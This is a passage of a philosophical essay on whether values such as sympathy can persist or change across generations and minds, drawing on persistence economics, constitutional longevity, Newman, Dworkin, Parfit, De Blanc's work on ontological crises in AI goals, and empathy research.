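Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, looked for a similar legacy. By the end of the slave trade, people were selling acquaintances. A missionary in Sierra Leone in the 1840s interviewed 144 former slaves and found that relatives or friends had sold almost a fifth of them. In such conditions it was useful to be suspicious, and parents might have taught their children to be.

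The two researchers used a 2005 survey that asked about 20,000 people in 17 African countries how much they trusted their relatives, neighbours and others. They estimated how many people slave traders had taken from each respondent's ethnic group between 1400 and 1900, relative to the size of the group's territory. Members of the groups that lost the most people by this measure were less trusting. The effect was small and accounted for roughly 1 percent of the variation in trust in neighbours.

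Bad local government could produce the same pattern even if nobody inherited mistrust. To test this, Nunn and Wantchekon compared the history of people's ancestors with the history of the place where they now lived. The ancestors' history mattered at least twice as much, which suggests that people took their mistrust with them when they moved. But nobody measured whether parents had passed it to their children. Slavers might also have captured more of the trusting people, and if trust is partly genetic, later generations could be less trusting because of that selection rather than teaching.

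The finding also doesn't show that mistrust is permanent. The study cites research on East Germans, who came to favour government intervention more than West Germans did during 45 years of division. The researchers expected the difference to disappear within 20 to 40 years of reunification. The slave trade lasted more than 400 years and ended only about a century before the 2005 survey, so its effects could still have been visible then even if they were fading.

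### Why neighbouring places mislead

Both studies compare places, and neighbouring places tend to be alike in many ways. The economist Morgan Kelly raised this problem in *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), and later worked out the details with Timothy Conley. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two random scores. The two scores were unrelated, but nearby towns had similar ones. A reliable test would find a "significant" link between the scores about 5 percent of the time. A standard test that ignored geography found one 38 percent of the time, because it treated each town as a separate piece of evidence when towns close together provided largely the same evidence.

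Conley and Kelly then re-tested 30 published studies with a method that allows for trends across the map and compares a few large regions. Only two results remained significant at the 5 percent level. A p-value is the chance of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if there were none. For the link between pogroms and Nazi votes, it rose from 0.012 to 0.07. For the link between the slave trade and trust in neighbours, it rose from less than 0.001 to 0.58, although Conley and Kelly had also added controls for three regions of western Nigeria.

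They say they aren't disproving any particular study. They re-tested one calculation from each, and they think the effects of distant history could be huge or trivial, because the data aren't good enough to tell which. Voigtländer and Voth can partly answer this criticism, because they also compared towns only a few miles apart, where broad regional trends should matter little. Their finding is weaker than it first looked but still fairly plausible, while the slave-trade result is now hard to rely on.

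Even if both results are correct, they show influence without steering, like the spread of farming. The people who burned their neighbours in 1349 weren't trying to affect an election in 1928, and slave traders didn't care whether Africans would trust each other in 2005.

### Change within a lifetime

Other values have changed within decades. In *World Value Drift*, Hanson discusses an analysis of 40 questions that the World Values Survey put to 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Overall, the countries' values moved apart, most of all on questions about authority and personal freedom, such as whether homosexuality or euthanasia is justifiable and whether children should be obedient. Between the first and latest surveys in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49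 percent in Pakistan.

Nearby countries became more alike over the same period, so people are probably picking up values from neighbouring countries as well as from their parents. The survey is a limited record of change because it samples different people each time and many countries joined late. Most of the divergence on the questions where answers changed fastest had happened by the fifth of the seven rounds. Those questions are about what people will tolerate, not whether they mind when others suffer.

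Sara Konrath, a social psychologist, and her colleagues came closer to measuring sympathy in *Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time* (2011). They combined 72 samples, totaling 13,737 students, who had filled in the same questionnaire between 1979 and 2009. Scores for empathic concern, the psychologists' term for sympathy, fell the most, but scores for seeing things from another person's point of view fell too. The fall was smaller than the publicity suggested. A blogger at Language Log calculated in *Psycho kids today* that average empathic concern had dropped from about 3.9 to 3.5, or roughly 10 percent, in a little over 20 years.

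Later studies found that empathy recovered. *The Kids Are Alright* (Konrath, Davis and colleagues, 2022) added data up to 2018, including two large surveys of American students, and found that empathy declined until 2008 and began to rise after the Great Recession. *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018* (Konrath, 2024) reports the same recovery for both measures. *Is Trait Empathy Still Declining in American College Students?* (Vitaglione and Van Allen, 2024), a much smaller study of 178 students, found a recovery on an emotional measure but a continued decline on a cognitive one.

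These students described themselves, so their scores may partly show how caring they wanted to seem. But nobody planned the fall or the recovery, and anyone who had extended the 2009 trend into the future would have been wrong within a few years.

### Binding successors on purpose

People who write constitutions usually want to bind their successors. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) studies how long they succeed. The University of Illinois's Cline Center summarises the book as finding that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years, the limit Jefferson proposed. The publisher's description gives nine years. The difference may come from how one counts constitutions still in force. On either figure, most constitutions fail within their writers' lifetimes.

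Many constitutions fail almost at once. Ginsburg told the University of Illinois News Bureau that there was "a lot of infant mortality" among the 760 or so constitutions in the project, whose average age was 16 years. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), which he co-wrote, identifies ambitious leaders as a principal threat and finds that wars and other crises put constitutions at risk.

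Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years, though many were written too recently to have done so. Norway's is one of the 14. *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (The Local, 2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton think it has lasted for 200 years mainly because it is so easy to change. Its drafters made it durable by letting later Norwegians rewrite it, so it is an example of successfully steering later values but not of fixing them.

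But a constitution and its values can last for different lengths of time. A new constitution may repeat most of the old one's principles, and people may stop following parts of a text that stays in place. The Rule of St Benedict, for example, has guided monasteries since the sixth century. One chapter explains how parents can give a young son to the monastery for life. Benedictines still read the Rule, but they no longer follow this practice.

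Benedict was still more successful than most founders. Monks in his tradition still pray together at set hours and own their goods in common, as he intended. They have no children to bring up in the Rule, so each generation recruits people who already find it attractive, and those who dislike it can stay away or leave. A founder can set up this kind of selection on purpose, and it seems to preserve values better than writing them into law for a whole country. It works because the monastery doesn't need to persuade everyone, but a plan to keep sympathy in a whole society would have to.

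People have also made deliberate efforts to pass on cruelty. Voigtländer and Voth describe how the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a 1337 attack on its Jews every year until 1968. Elsewhere, passion plays often portrayed Jews as killers of God, and churches displayed obscene carvings of them. So some of the persistence of antisemitism in German towns was intended, though by a long series of people who each chose to continue the custom.

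### Whether sympathy changed or only its range

In 1935 a schoolgirl in Hamburg wrote to *Der Stürmer*, the most anti-Jewish of the Nazi newspapers. Voigtländer and Voth reprint her letter. She complained that some of her classmates walked arm in arm with Jewish friends while wearing the uniform of the Nazi girls' league. When she confronted them, they told her Jews were human beings too. She worried about what these friendships would do to the girls' souls.

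The letter is hateful, but its writer doesn't seem to lack sympathy. She is anxious about her German classmates but excludes the Jewish ones from her concern. The girls she was complaining about had grown up in the same city at the same time, yet they set different limits on their sympathy.

Much of what people call moral progress may be a change of this kind. Americans who came to oppose slavery extended to enslaved people a sympathy they already felt for their families. Over the long run, the range of people who receive this sympathy has widened a great deal in many places, since most countries now at least formally protect groups that earlier societies enslaved or burned. But it can also shrink, as it did in Germany within a few years. The slave trade may have shrunk it even among relatives, though mistrust isn't the same as a lack of sympathy, since a mother can love a son she wouldn't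 trust with money.

The World Values Survey gives only indirect evidence of widening. On the questions where countries diverged most, people in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more tolerant, while average attitudes in Asia and Africa hardly changed. Tolerance may also come from indifference, since someone can think that divorce is nobody else's business without caring how divorced people feel.

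The student questionnaires are more relevant because they ask how much concern people feel in general. Those scores moved by about a tenth and then turned back. Together with the history, this suggests that people's capacity for sympathy has changed little, while the range of those they sympathize with has changed enormously. The evidence that the capacity has changed little is thin, because there are no comparable questionnaires from earlier centuries. If it is right, biology has preserved the capacity, while upbringing, religion and law have mostly determined who benefits from it. People who hope to pass on sympathy by cultural means would then have much less practice at preserving the capacity than the record first suggests.

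### From centuries to the far future

In general, the fact that a value has survived for one period can't give much assurance that it will survive for a longer one, and the far future is vastly longer than recorded history. Suppose that no human society has lost sympathy in the past 10,000 years, or 400 generations. If the risk of losing it were 0.75 percent in each generation, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of it surviving that long, and 5 percent is the usual threshold for ruling a hypothesis out. At that risk, sympathy would also have only about a 5 percent chance of lasting another 400 generations.

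The records of thousands of past societies, like those of Conley and Kelly's neighbouring towns, are not independent. They are closer to one observation than to thousands, because all of these societies consisted of people with nearly the same brains. If genetic engineering or a change to artificial minds removed that similarity, all the records would become much less informative at once.

The evidence about methods may carry over better. Laws fail in crises, and people stop obeying parts of a text they still revere. Customs can last for centuries if each generation continues them, but trade and migration weaken them. These are good reasons to doubt that schooling and law could fix the values of distant successors, though they are less relevant to stored minds. A government that wanted to use the new technology might even find some encouragement in the German towns, because old hatreds lasted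 best there among people who rarely met outsiders.

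## When a changed value is still the same value

Voigtländer and Voth say that antisemitism lasted for six centuries in some German towns, which requires treating the hatred of 1349 and the hatred of 1928 as one thing. But medieval persecutors sometimes spared Jews who accepted baptism, while the Nazis classified people by their grandparents and ignored baptism. A historian could describe this as one hatred that changed form, or as an old hatred that gave way to a new one. The same difficulty will arise with sympathy, because the ways successors care about others may differ from ours at least as much as these two hatreds differed from each other.

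### Four criteria

One criterion is content, meaning that a later holder has the same value if it cares about the same thing. But we can describe what people care about more or less broadly. The mother whose son burned his hand wants *his* pain to stop, but she also wants a child's pain to stop and, more broadly, wants pain to stop. A successor that relieves the pain of strangers agrees with her on the broad description but not on the narrow one.

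Another criterion is role, meaning how the value affects its holder's thought and action. The mother's concern makes her notice the burn, drop whatever she is doing and feel guilty about leaving the stove on. A company that prints "We care" on all its letters has the content of concern without its role if the words never affect what anyone there does.

A criterion of descent instead requires an unbroken line of holders, each of whom received the value from the one before and endorsed the next change to it. Aliens who evolved sympathy on their own would fail this test even if their sympathy were exactly like ours.

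The remaining criterion is the original holder's reflective endorsement. In the mother's case, this means that she would, on reflection, recognise the later value as a form of what she already cared about. Her approval of the change isn't enough, because people often approve of replacing one value with another. For example, a man who lived for gambling may be very glad that he now lives for his garden, but he has replaced his old value rather than kept it in a new form.

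### From relatives to strangers and animals

Suppose that people who care only about their relatives have descendants who care about strangers, and later about animals too. Whether the content of the value has changed depends on what the first people were responding to. A mother who holds her son's burned hand under cold water would still do so if a hospital told her that it had mixed up two newborns and the boy was not related to her. So kinship may explain how she came to care without being what she cares about. But she wouldn't do as much for every other boy, so part of what she cares about is him in particular. Her concern about pain can extend to strangers and animals, but her concern for him in particular can't.

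When care extends to strangers and animals, it usually has less influence on what people do. Parents get up in the night for a feverish child, while most people who care about distant strangers give a little money to charity, and many who care about animals still eat them. Strangers and animals have gained something from this wider care, but far less than a child gains from a parent's.

Descent is easy to satisfy if people widened their concern willingly, since someone who cares about a nephew can endorse caring about the nephew's friends. If a conqueror forced them to widen it, the line of descent is broken, even if their grandchildren were grateful.

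How the original holders would judge the change probably depends on who it made worse off. A villager who had lived through a famine might be appalled to see her descendants feeding strangers while a cousin went hungry. If her relatives were as safe as before, she would have much less to object to, and with enough reflection she might see the wider concern as her own. On balance, this looks like the same value, extended to more people and felt less intensely.

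### From honour to respect

An eighteenth-century gentleman might have to fight a duel if another gentleman insulted him. An insult from a servant didn't call for a duel, because the servant had no comparable honour at stake. Many people now believe that everyone deserves respect, and that nobody should have to risk their life for it.

Honour meant standing above other people, while respect for persons gives everyone the same standing, so the content of the value has changed a great deal. Its role has changed less, since people are still furious when humiliated and still demand apologies. But they now also demand respect for strangers, which the old code rarely required.

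Law may provide the clearest line of descent from an older value to a modern one. "Dignity" once meant high rank. Roman law generally spared people of rank from flogging and crucifixion, and modern bans on degrading punishment extend similar protection to everybody. The legal philosopher Waldron (2009) thinks it is probably a mistake to treat dignity as a moral idea first, because law has deep principles of its own, not just those it borrows from morality. If he is right, a value can change its form in the law before most people's feelings change. The continuity is still imperfect, since people who already had high status often fought to keep it to themselves.

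The gentleman would probably refuse to recognise the result as the value he held. He might say that a rank everybody holds is no rank at all. He could change his mind if he decided that he had really valued never having to grovel, and that looking down on others had been incidental. Unless he discovers something like this, respect for persons seems closer to a new value that people built partly from an old one.

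### A chain in which every step is endorsed

Now suppose that the mother's family keeps improving on her concern for thousands of years. Her grandchildren decide it is better to prevent burns than to treat them, so they put guards on every stove. Their descendants alter their own nerves so that an injury gives a warning but doesn't hurt. Later generations notice that watching someone else in trouble still hurts, so they remove the wince too. Their successors decide it is wrong to create anyone who might still suffer, and from then on create only minds that can't. The last generation discovers a valley where people still have babies in the old way, and painlessly kills everyone there in their sleep so that no child will ever burn a hand again.

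The mother would abhor what the value's later holders did, yet the chain passes the test of descent, because each generation thought carefully about the next change and approved of it. It even passes the test of content if the content is that suffering should end, and the value shapes its holders' actions more than ever.

Endorsement doesn't add up over many steps. Small approved changes can reverse a value as well as wear it away, because approving of one doesn't commit anyone to approving of the next. We can picture each generation's values as an arrow and measure the agreement between two generations by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. This is 1 for complete agreement, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 for complete opposition. If every generation turns the arrow by 5 degrees, its agreement with the previous one is

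cos 5° ≈ 0.996

After 18 generations of turning the same way, the arrow is at right angles to the mother's, and the agreement is 0. After 36 generations, the agreement is −1, even though everyone in the chain differed only slightly from their parents.

The damage is so great because every turn goes the same way. If each generation turned the arrow 5 degrees in a random direction, the average agreement with the mother after 36 generations would be 0.996³⁶, or about 0.87. Steady pressure such as selection is therefore far more dangerous to a value than random drift at the same speed, and people living through either might not notice the difference.

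### The brave officer

The debate about personal identity contains a problem of the same shape. John Locke held that you are the same person as someone in the past if and only if you are conscious of having done what that person did, and his critics took this consciousness to mean memory. *Intransitivity and criteria of personal identity* (Pomona College, 2010) reprints Thomas Reid's 1785 reply. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As an officer, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's theory, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, so the general must be the same person as the boy. But the general doesn't remember being the boy, so the theory also implies that he isn't. *Tracing Reid's 'Brave Officer' Objection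 Back to Berkeley* (Gordon-Roth, 2019) follows the objection back to an earlier philosopher, George Berkeley.

Unlike memory and endorsement, identity is transitive, so if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

Derek Parfit's answer distinguishes two relations, which he calls connectedness and continuity in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and it comes in degrees. Continuity is a chain of such links. The general has no direct memory of the flogging, but he is continuous with the boy through the officer. Because continuity is transitive, a theory that relies on it avoids Reid's contradiction, as the University of Notre Dame's *Parfit on theories of personal identity* explains.

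Stepwise endorsement gives a value continuity, so Parfit's answer allows us to say that the mother's family has had a single value with one long history, just as we say that the general was once a boy. But this gives the mother no reason to be content with the last generation. According to notes from the University of Kentucky, Parfit thought that connectedness may matter more than continuity, and the mother's value is no longer connected to theirs. She is also worse off than the general, because he has only forgotten something, while she would have fought her own descendants to save the people in the valley.

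Reid would have resisted the comparison with persons, because he believed that a person is indivisible and so nobody can be partly the same person as before. He thought memory is our evidence of who we are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* stresses that he didn't think it makes us who we are. But he treated other things differently. He said that today's pain may resemble yesterday's but can't be the same pain. He also thought that we call a regiment or a warship the same after all its soldiers or timbers have been replaced, but only for convenience.

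A value that a family hands down for thousands of years is surely more like a regiment than like one of Reid's persons. If so, whether it is still the same value is partly a question about words. But the mother's horror doesn't depend on which words we use. The family could have prevented the massacre by comparing each proposed change with her values as well as with those of the previous generation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's stored originals would make that comparison possible.

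### Telling growth from decay

Comparing everything with the beginning has a drawback too, since a change can shock the founders and still follow from what they believed. John Henry Newman worked on this problem in 1845, when he was an Anglican clergyman on the point of becoming a Catholic. He had to explain how Catholic doctrine could have grown so much since the time of the apostles and still be the same faith. In the chapter that appears online as Newman Reader's *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions*, he lists seven "notes" of a healthy development:

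1. It preserves its type, as an animal does while it grows, even if it ends up looking as different as a butterfly does from a grub.
2. It keeps the principles that produced its earlier doctrines.
3. It can absorb ideas from outside without falling apart.
4. Its later stages follow logically from the earlier ones, whether or not anyone reasoned them out at the time.
5. Early hints anticipate what comes later. The author of the first monastic rule wanted a library in every house, for instance, long before French Benedictines became famous for their scholarship.
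6. It protects and adds to its past and doesn't reverse it.
7. It stays vigorous for a long time, whereas Newman thought corruption soon ends in collapse.

The widening of sympathy does well on most of these notes. Even in societies that cared mainly about relatives, somebody must occasionally have fed a stranger's child. It meets the sixth note only if the mother's descendants still care about their own children as well as everyone else's. People who loved humanity but neglected their families would have replaced her concern rather than added to it. The massacre in the valley fails the same note, because a concern that began by protecting a child ended by killing children.

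The massacre might pass the fourth note, though, which wouldn't have surprised Newman. He thought Luther's creed had led by orderly steps to unbelief, and he called this "a faithful development of the original idea". He meant this as criticism, because he saw the orderly descent as evidence of what had been wrong with the idea from the start. Perhaps the mother should worry about her own value in the same way. If her concern really was that suffering should end, then her family followed it to its conclusion, and the lesson is that she cared, or should have cared, about more than that.

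Newman also warns, as Yudkowsky did, that shock at a change proves little. Saint Peter must have been horrified when a vision told him to eat animals that his religion counted as unclean, but Newman thought the command was already implicit in the faith Peter taught. Newman's other warning is that a value can be lost while its outward forms remain. Augustus ended the Roman Republic but kept its offices and held most of them himself, so little seemed to have changed. Successors who kept hospitals, charities and the word "sympathy" but no longer cared about anyone might likewise have lost more than successors who abandoned all three but still cared.

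The notes don't settle hard cases. Newman first called them "tests", but *Development of Doctrine*, from the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, says that none is conclusive. Church Life Journal's *John Henry Newman and the Possibility of Doctrinal Corruption* describes how differently his contemporaries and predecessors judged the same history. The historian Edward Gibbon and Newman's own brother Francis saw the whole system as one corruption after another. The theologians Edward Pusey and Ignaz von Döllinger accepted most of it and thought serious corruption began only in the nineteenth century. Newman saw healthy growth throughout. Much of this disagreement was about which parts of the faith were essential, and no list of notes can decide that. Faithfulness is also not a merit in itself, since a hatred that stayed vigorous for six centuries would easily pass the seventh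 note.

### What "cruel" means

The United States Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual" punishments. When the ban came into force in 1791, American courts regularly sentenced people to death, and hardly anyone thought the ban forbade this. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in The New York Review of Books in 1972 that a later court could find the death penalty cruel without changing what the Constitution says.

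Ronald Dworkin imagines telling his children not to treat people unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but he expects them to apply the instruction to situations he hasn't thought of. If one of them later convinces him that something he considered fair is unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it from the start. He gave them the *concept* of fairness. People share a concept if they agree on many standard cases and use them to argue about the rest. If he had told his children to settle every hard case by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, he would have given them a *conception* of fairness, which is a particular theory of what makes the standard cases unfair.

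Dworkin thinks the framers handed down the concept of cruelty. A later review of his work, also in The New York Review of Books, points out that they knew how to write a fixed rule when they wanted one. For example, they required a president to be at least thirty-five, rather than simply mature. The gap between a concept and its authors' opinions can be very wide. The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts* notes that the people who wrote the guarantee of "equal protection of the laws" clearly didn't intend it to ban discrimination by sex. On Dworkin's view, judges still have to ask whether such discrimination denies people equal protection.

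Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, he held that a bill of rights is meant to stop later societies from departing too far from the values of the society that wrote it, so the meaning of "cruel" has to stay close to eighteenth-century practice. Scalia is asking for something like the original holders' endorsement, but he would go by what they thought at the time, while Dworkin's father is open to persuasion.

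Dworkin's distinction makes the criterion of content easier to use. The mother has never met an artificial mind, but a successor who thinks it cruel to leave one in distress can share her concept of cruelty and differ only over what counts as cruel. They must still agree about the standard cases. If the successor saw nothing cruel in holding a child's hand against a hot stove, the successor would mean something else by the word.

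The last generation of the mother's family might claim only to have a better conception of relieving suffering than she had. Dworkin can reply that people who receive a concept have to try to meet its standard and may fail. A moral realist will find that reply natural. An anti-realist can say instead that the family's theory fits the standard cases very badly. Everyone who shares the concept agrees that cold water is a good response to a burnt hand, but the family's theory implies that killing the boy in his sleep would have been better, so it fails to explain the case it was meant to explain.

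### Growing into a value

Dworkin's father can recognise a better conception of fairness when he hears the argument for it. Some values are harder to judge in advance, because a person has to acquire them before she can see what is good about them. For example, someone might take a classical music class because she suspects there is more in the music than she can hear, but she can't yet say what she will love about it in ten years. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Callard (2018) calls such a person an aspirant.

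Callard starts from a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out the consequences of who she already was. If they don't follow, luck or other people changed her, and she didn't change herself. Callard discusses an investment banker who left Wall Street for clown school. He had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager, so although the move took courage, he had nothing to learn about what he valued. The music student does have something to learn, but she isn't changing at random.

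Callard's solution is to let the later self set the standard. The earlier self has an inkling of a value she can't fully grasp, and she tries to live up to the person who will grasp it. Callard compares her to sailors who have to rebuild their boat at sea. They can never step off it, but they don't have to replace each plank with a similar one, so they could gradually turn a rowing boat into a warship.

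People may come to care about animals in this way. A farmer's daughter feels uneasy when her father kills a pig, but she can't say why. Years of friendship with somebody who minds the killing more than she does may teach her what was bothering her. It would be a mistake to test her later concern for pigs by asking what she would have thought of it as a girl, because she understood so little of it then.

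This is a problem for the criterion of original endorsement, but Callard's alternative has a worse problem when extended from one life to many generations. If the later holder sets the standard, the last generation of the mother's family meets it, because it thoroughly approves of itself. Callard could answer that an aspirant is already reaching for the value she ends up with, and nobody in the family was reaching for a massacre. That difference is real, but a recruit to a cult may also begin with an inkling, rely on mentors and say afterwards that she has found what she was always looking for.

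A more modest view may be enough. Ben Wolfson objects in his review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, that Callard gives her learners a peculiar reason with two faces, when she could have said that they partly grasp an ordinary one. If partial grasp is what matters, we can still use the original holder's verdict as the test, as long as we let her learn before she gives it. The girl could begin to see what is good about caring for pigs if her friend showed her. If the mother heard the best case for the massacre, she would learn only that it prevented pain, which she already understood, and she would still be horrified.

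### When the concepts disappear

Learning about the world can threaten an agent's goal even if nobody tries to change the goal. De Blanc (2011) studied this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is an agent's picture of what the world contains. De Blanc imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and which understands temperature as the movement of atoms. Its builders then replace its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. The goal now refers to things missing from the agent's picture of the world, so the agent can't work out which situations would satisfy it.

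People have crises of this kind too. Someone may be kind to strangers because they believe that strangers have immortal souls, and then stop believing in souls. Many people in this position go on being kind and say they must have cared about something else. De Blanc thought it would be worth finding out how they do this.

One way around the problem is to define the agent's goal in terms of its sensor readings, since its sensors stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejected this because the people who build an agent care about the world, and those readings are only a stand-in for it.

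His own method translates the goal from the old picture into the new one. He represents each picture as a model with a limited number of states. The current state and the agent's action determine how likely each next state is, and the current state determines what the agent is likely to sense. The method then searches for two maps, one from new states to old and one from old to new, that let each model stand in for the other as well as possible.

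To test a pair of maps, the method translates a state from the new model into the old one and uses the old model to predict what an action would do. It then translates that prediction back and compares it with the new model's prediction. It repeats this for every state and action, in both directions, and makes a similar comparison for what the agent would sense. It measures the errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and adds them up. The best maps have the smallest total.

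A new state need not correspond to a single old one. Let φ(o, s) be the share of new state s that the map assigns to old state o, and let U(o) be the worth of o according to the old goal. The worth of s is then

U′(s) = Σ φ(o, s) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all the old states.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best maps the search found matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. They assigned 0.503 of the new middle square to the old second square and 0.496 to the old third. The agent's goal is unchanged because the new right end matches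 the old one.

Other goals come through less neatly. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, so that the second square was worth 1 and the others nothing. In the five-square corridor the second square is still worth 1, but the middle square is now worth

0.503 × 1 + 0.496 × 0 = 0.503

So the agent will count standing in the middle as half a success, although its original goal didn't include half successes. The 0.503 measures how well one description fits another, not uncertainty about where the agent is.

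De Blanc called the method ad hoc and offered it as a way of opening the subject. He acknowledged that it applies only to models of this simple kind, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent keeps the same senses and possible actions. Even for the corridor, the search settled on different answers in different runs, and he reported the best of ten.

A goal that concerns suffering may run into a deeper difficulty. Suppose a robot looks after patients during surgery. In its old model, a patient is either in pain and crying out, which has a value of −1, or asleep and silent, which has a value of 0. The robot then learns of a third state, in which a drug has paralysed the patient, who is awake and in agony but can't make a sound or respond to anything the robot does. If the map assigned this state to "in pain", the old model would wrongly predict a cry. Assigning it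 to "asleep" correctly predicts silence, so the method will choose "asleep" and give the patient's agony a value of 0.

A person who learned about such patients would want to help them, because the person never cared about the cry for its own sake. De Blanc's method compares only how states behave and what they look like to the agent, so it can't identify which feature of the old state the goal was about. It also has to match every new state to something, because the shares must add up to 1, so it produces an answer even if the old concept has no counterpart in the new picture. Successors who meet unfamiliar minds could make the same mistake while believing they had kept their founders' goal exactly.

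### If sameness comes in degrees

Parfit compares people with nations. After the Norman Conquest, England had new rulers and a partly new system of government, but most of the same people. Once we know how much of each continued, he argues, there is no further fact about whether the nation survived. The same is probably true of values. If we knew everything about what some successors care about, how they act on it, how they came to care about it and what the mother would say, we might find that her sympathy had mostly survived, and there would be no further fact to discover.

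People who plan for the future would then have to stop treating a value's survival as all or nothing. Suppose one plan has a 50 percent chance of preserving sympathy exactly and otherwise loses it, while another is certain to preserve something 70 percent like it. The first plan scores 0.5 and the second scores 0 if only exact preservation counts, but the second is better, by 0.7 to 0.5, if partial survival counts in proportion. That proportion can mislead, because some parts of a value may matter more than others. If the missing 30 percent were the ability to recognise suffering in unfamiliar minds, and most minds in the far future were unfamiliar, the second plan might preserve very little of what mattered.

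If sameness of value is a matter of degree, it is also less important to identify a single heir. A classical utilitarian who would fill the universe with bliss and a negative utilitarian who would empty it may both have started from ordinary sympathy. Their values can't both be identical to the original, because they differ from each other. Parfit discussed people who divide in two, and suggested that if each half is related to the original as closely as in ordinary survival, identity can't be what matters. Founders could likewise ask how much each heir has kept of what the founders cared about, rather than which heir is the true one.

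Somebody may still need to decide when a value has changed too much to count as the same one. Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who expects to inherit vast estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her never to agree, and to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. Years later he asks her to revoke it. Parfit says that we can choose when to speak of a new self, as we can choose when to say that medieval England ended. But the wife can't choose whether to believe that the man she married has gone. Founders could similarly instruct the guardians of an institution to stop obeying successors who no longer cared about suffering. The point at which they judged that concern to be lost would be partly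 arbitrary, even though the loss itself would be real.

### It depends on who is asking

The right criterion can also depend on why someone is asking. A historian who wants to know where an idea came from needs descent, and has no reason to care whether the founders would have liked the result. A court that enforces a constitution has to decide whether its authors laid down a concept or a conception. Someone in pain mainly wants to know about role, because they care whether the powerful will notice and help. The people in the valley would not be comforted to learn that their killers' value descended from an admirable one.

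The answer depends on the purpose of the question, but it isn't arbitrary. Once the family says what it wants to know, the facts determine the answer. The last generation of the mother's family would certainly choose descent as the criterion, because it gives the answer they want. But if they want to know whether the family has done what the mother hoped for, the answer is no.

People deciding now what to pass on are the original holders, and the hopes in question are theirs, so their own reflective endorsement seems the most important of the four tests. Yudkowsky's view that values improve only by standards already present in human brains relies on a similar test. They would still have to decide which kind of reflection to trust, as with every idealised procedure, and allow for what they, like Callard's learners, can't yet see. Descent alone should matter very little to them. They could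 also care about role for the sake of whoever will be suffering, though a successor might do well by that standard while giving the mother nothing she would recognise as feeling.

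## Whether sympathy can survive in a different kind of mind

When the mother winces at her son's burnt hand, she feels some of his pain, understands that it is his, and wants it to stop. People quite often do one of these without the others, so we can ask which of them a successor without a body would need. If people could never do one without the others, such a successor would probably lose all three.

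### Sharing, understanding and caring

Psychologists usually divide empathy into two kinds. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of language models, defines cognitive empathy as the ability to identify what somebody feels, and affective empathy as the ability to respond to it appropriately. A person can recognise distress and offer no support, or respond emotionally without understanding what is wrong. This broad definition of affective empathy still combines sharing somebody's feeling with wanting to help them, and either can occur without the other.

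The social psychologist Daniel Batson spent much of his career separating concern for others from the wish to relieve one's own distress. In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), he and his colleagues had 44 female students watch a young woman called Elaine, who seemed to be getting electric shocks but was really acting on videotape. To try to increase concern for Elaine, the researchers led half the students to think that she shared their values and interests. They also told half the students that they could leave after two of the ten rounds, and the rest that they had to watch all ten. Each student then had a chance to take Elaine's place.

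Someone who only wants to stop feeling upset will leave if leaving is easy. When Elaine seemed unlike them, 64 percent of the students who had to keep watching took her place, but only 18 percent of those who could leave did. When she seemed like them, 91 percent took her place even when they could leave. Concern for Elaine evidently worked differently from distress at the sight of her. However, each group had only eleven students, and the psychologist Robert Cialdini later objected that people may help others because they see something of themselves in them, which would make the motive less selfless than it seemed.

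Understanding what other people think and caring about them are also separable. *Feeling, Caring, Knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16. The boys with psychopathic tendencies were about as good as ordinary boys at working out what other people were thinking, but said they cared less about the victims of aggression. The boys with autism had trouble with this task, but reported as much concern for victims as ordinary boys did. The groups were small and the boys described their own feelings, so the contrast is probably less neat than these results suggest.

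Even a mind that can share others' feelings may not do so. Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 psychopathic offenders while they watched films of hands hurting or caressing each other. Brain areas that are active when a person feels such touch were less active in the offenders than in other people. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared.

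The best-known explanation of shared feeling, mirror neurons, is in doubt. Gregory Hickok, a neuroscientist, argues in *The Myth of Mirror Neurons* (2014) that these cells don't explain how people understand one another. He points out that people who can no longer speak after a stroke can often still understand speech, so understanding an action can't depend on being able to perform it. Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto found in 2010 that 37 people with Möbius syndrome, whose faces have been paralysed since birth, recognised facial expressions about as well as anyone else. Mirroring may still play some part in sympathy, but this evidence makes it harder to argue that a mind without a human body couldn't understand what a human feels.

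### Whether understanding pain makes anyone care

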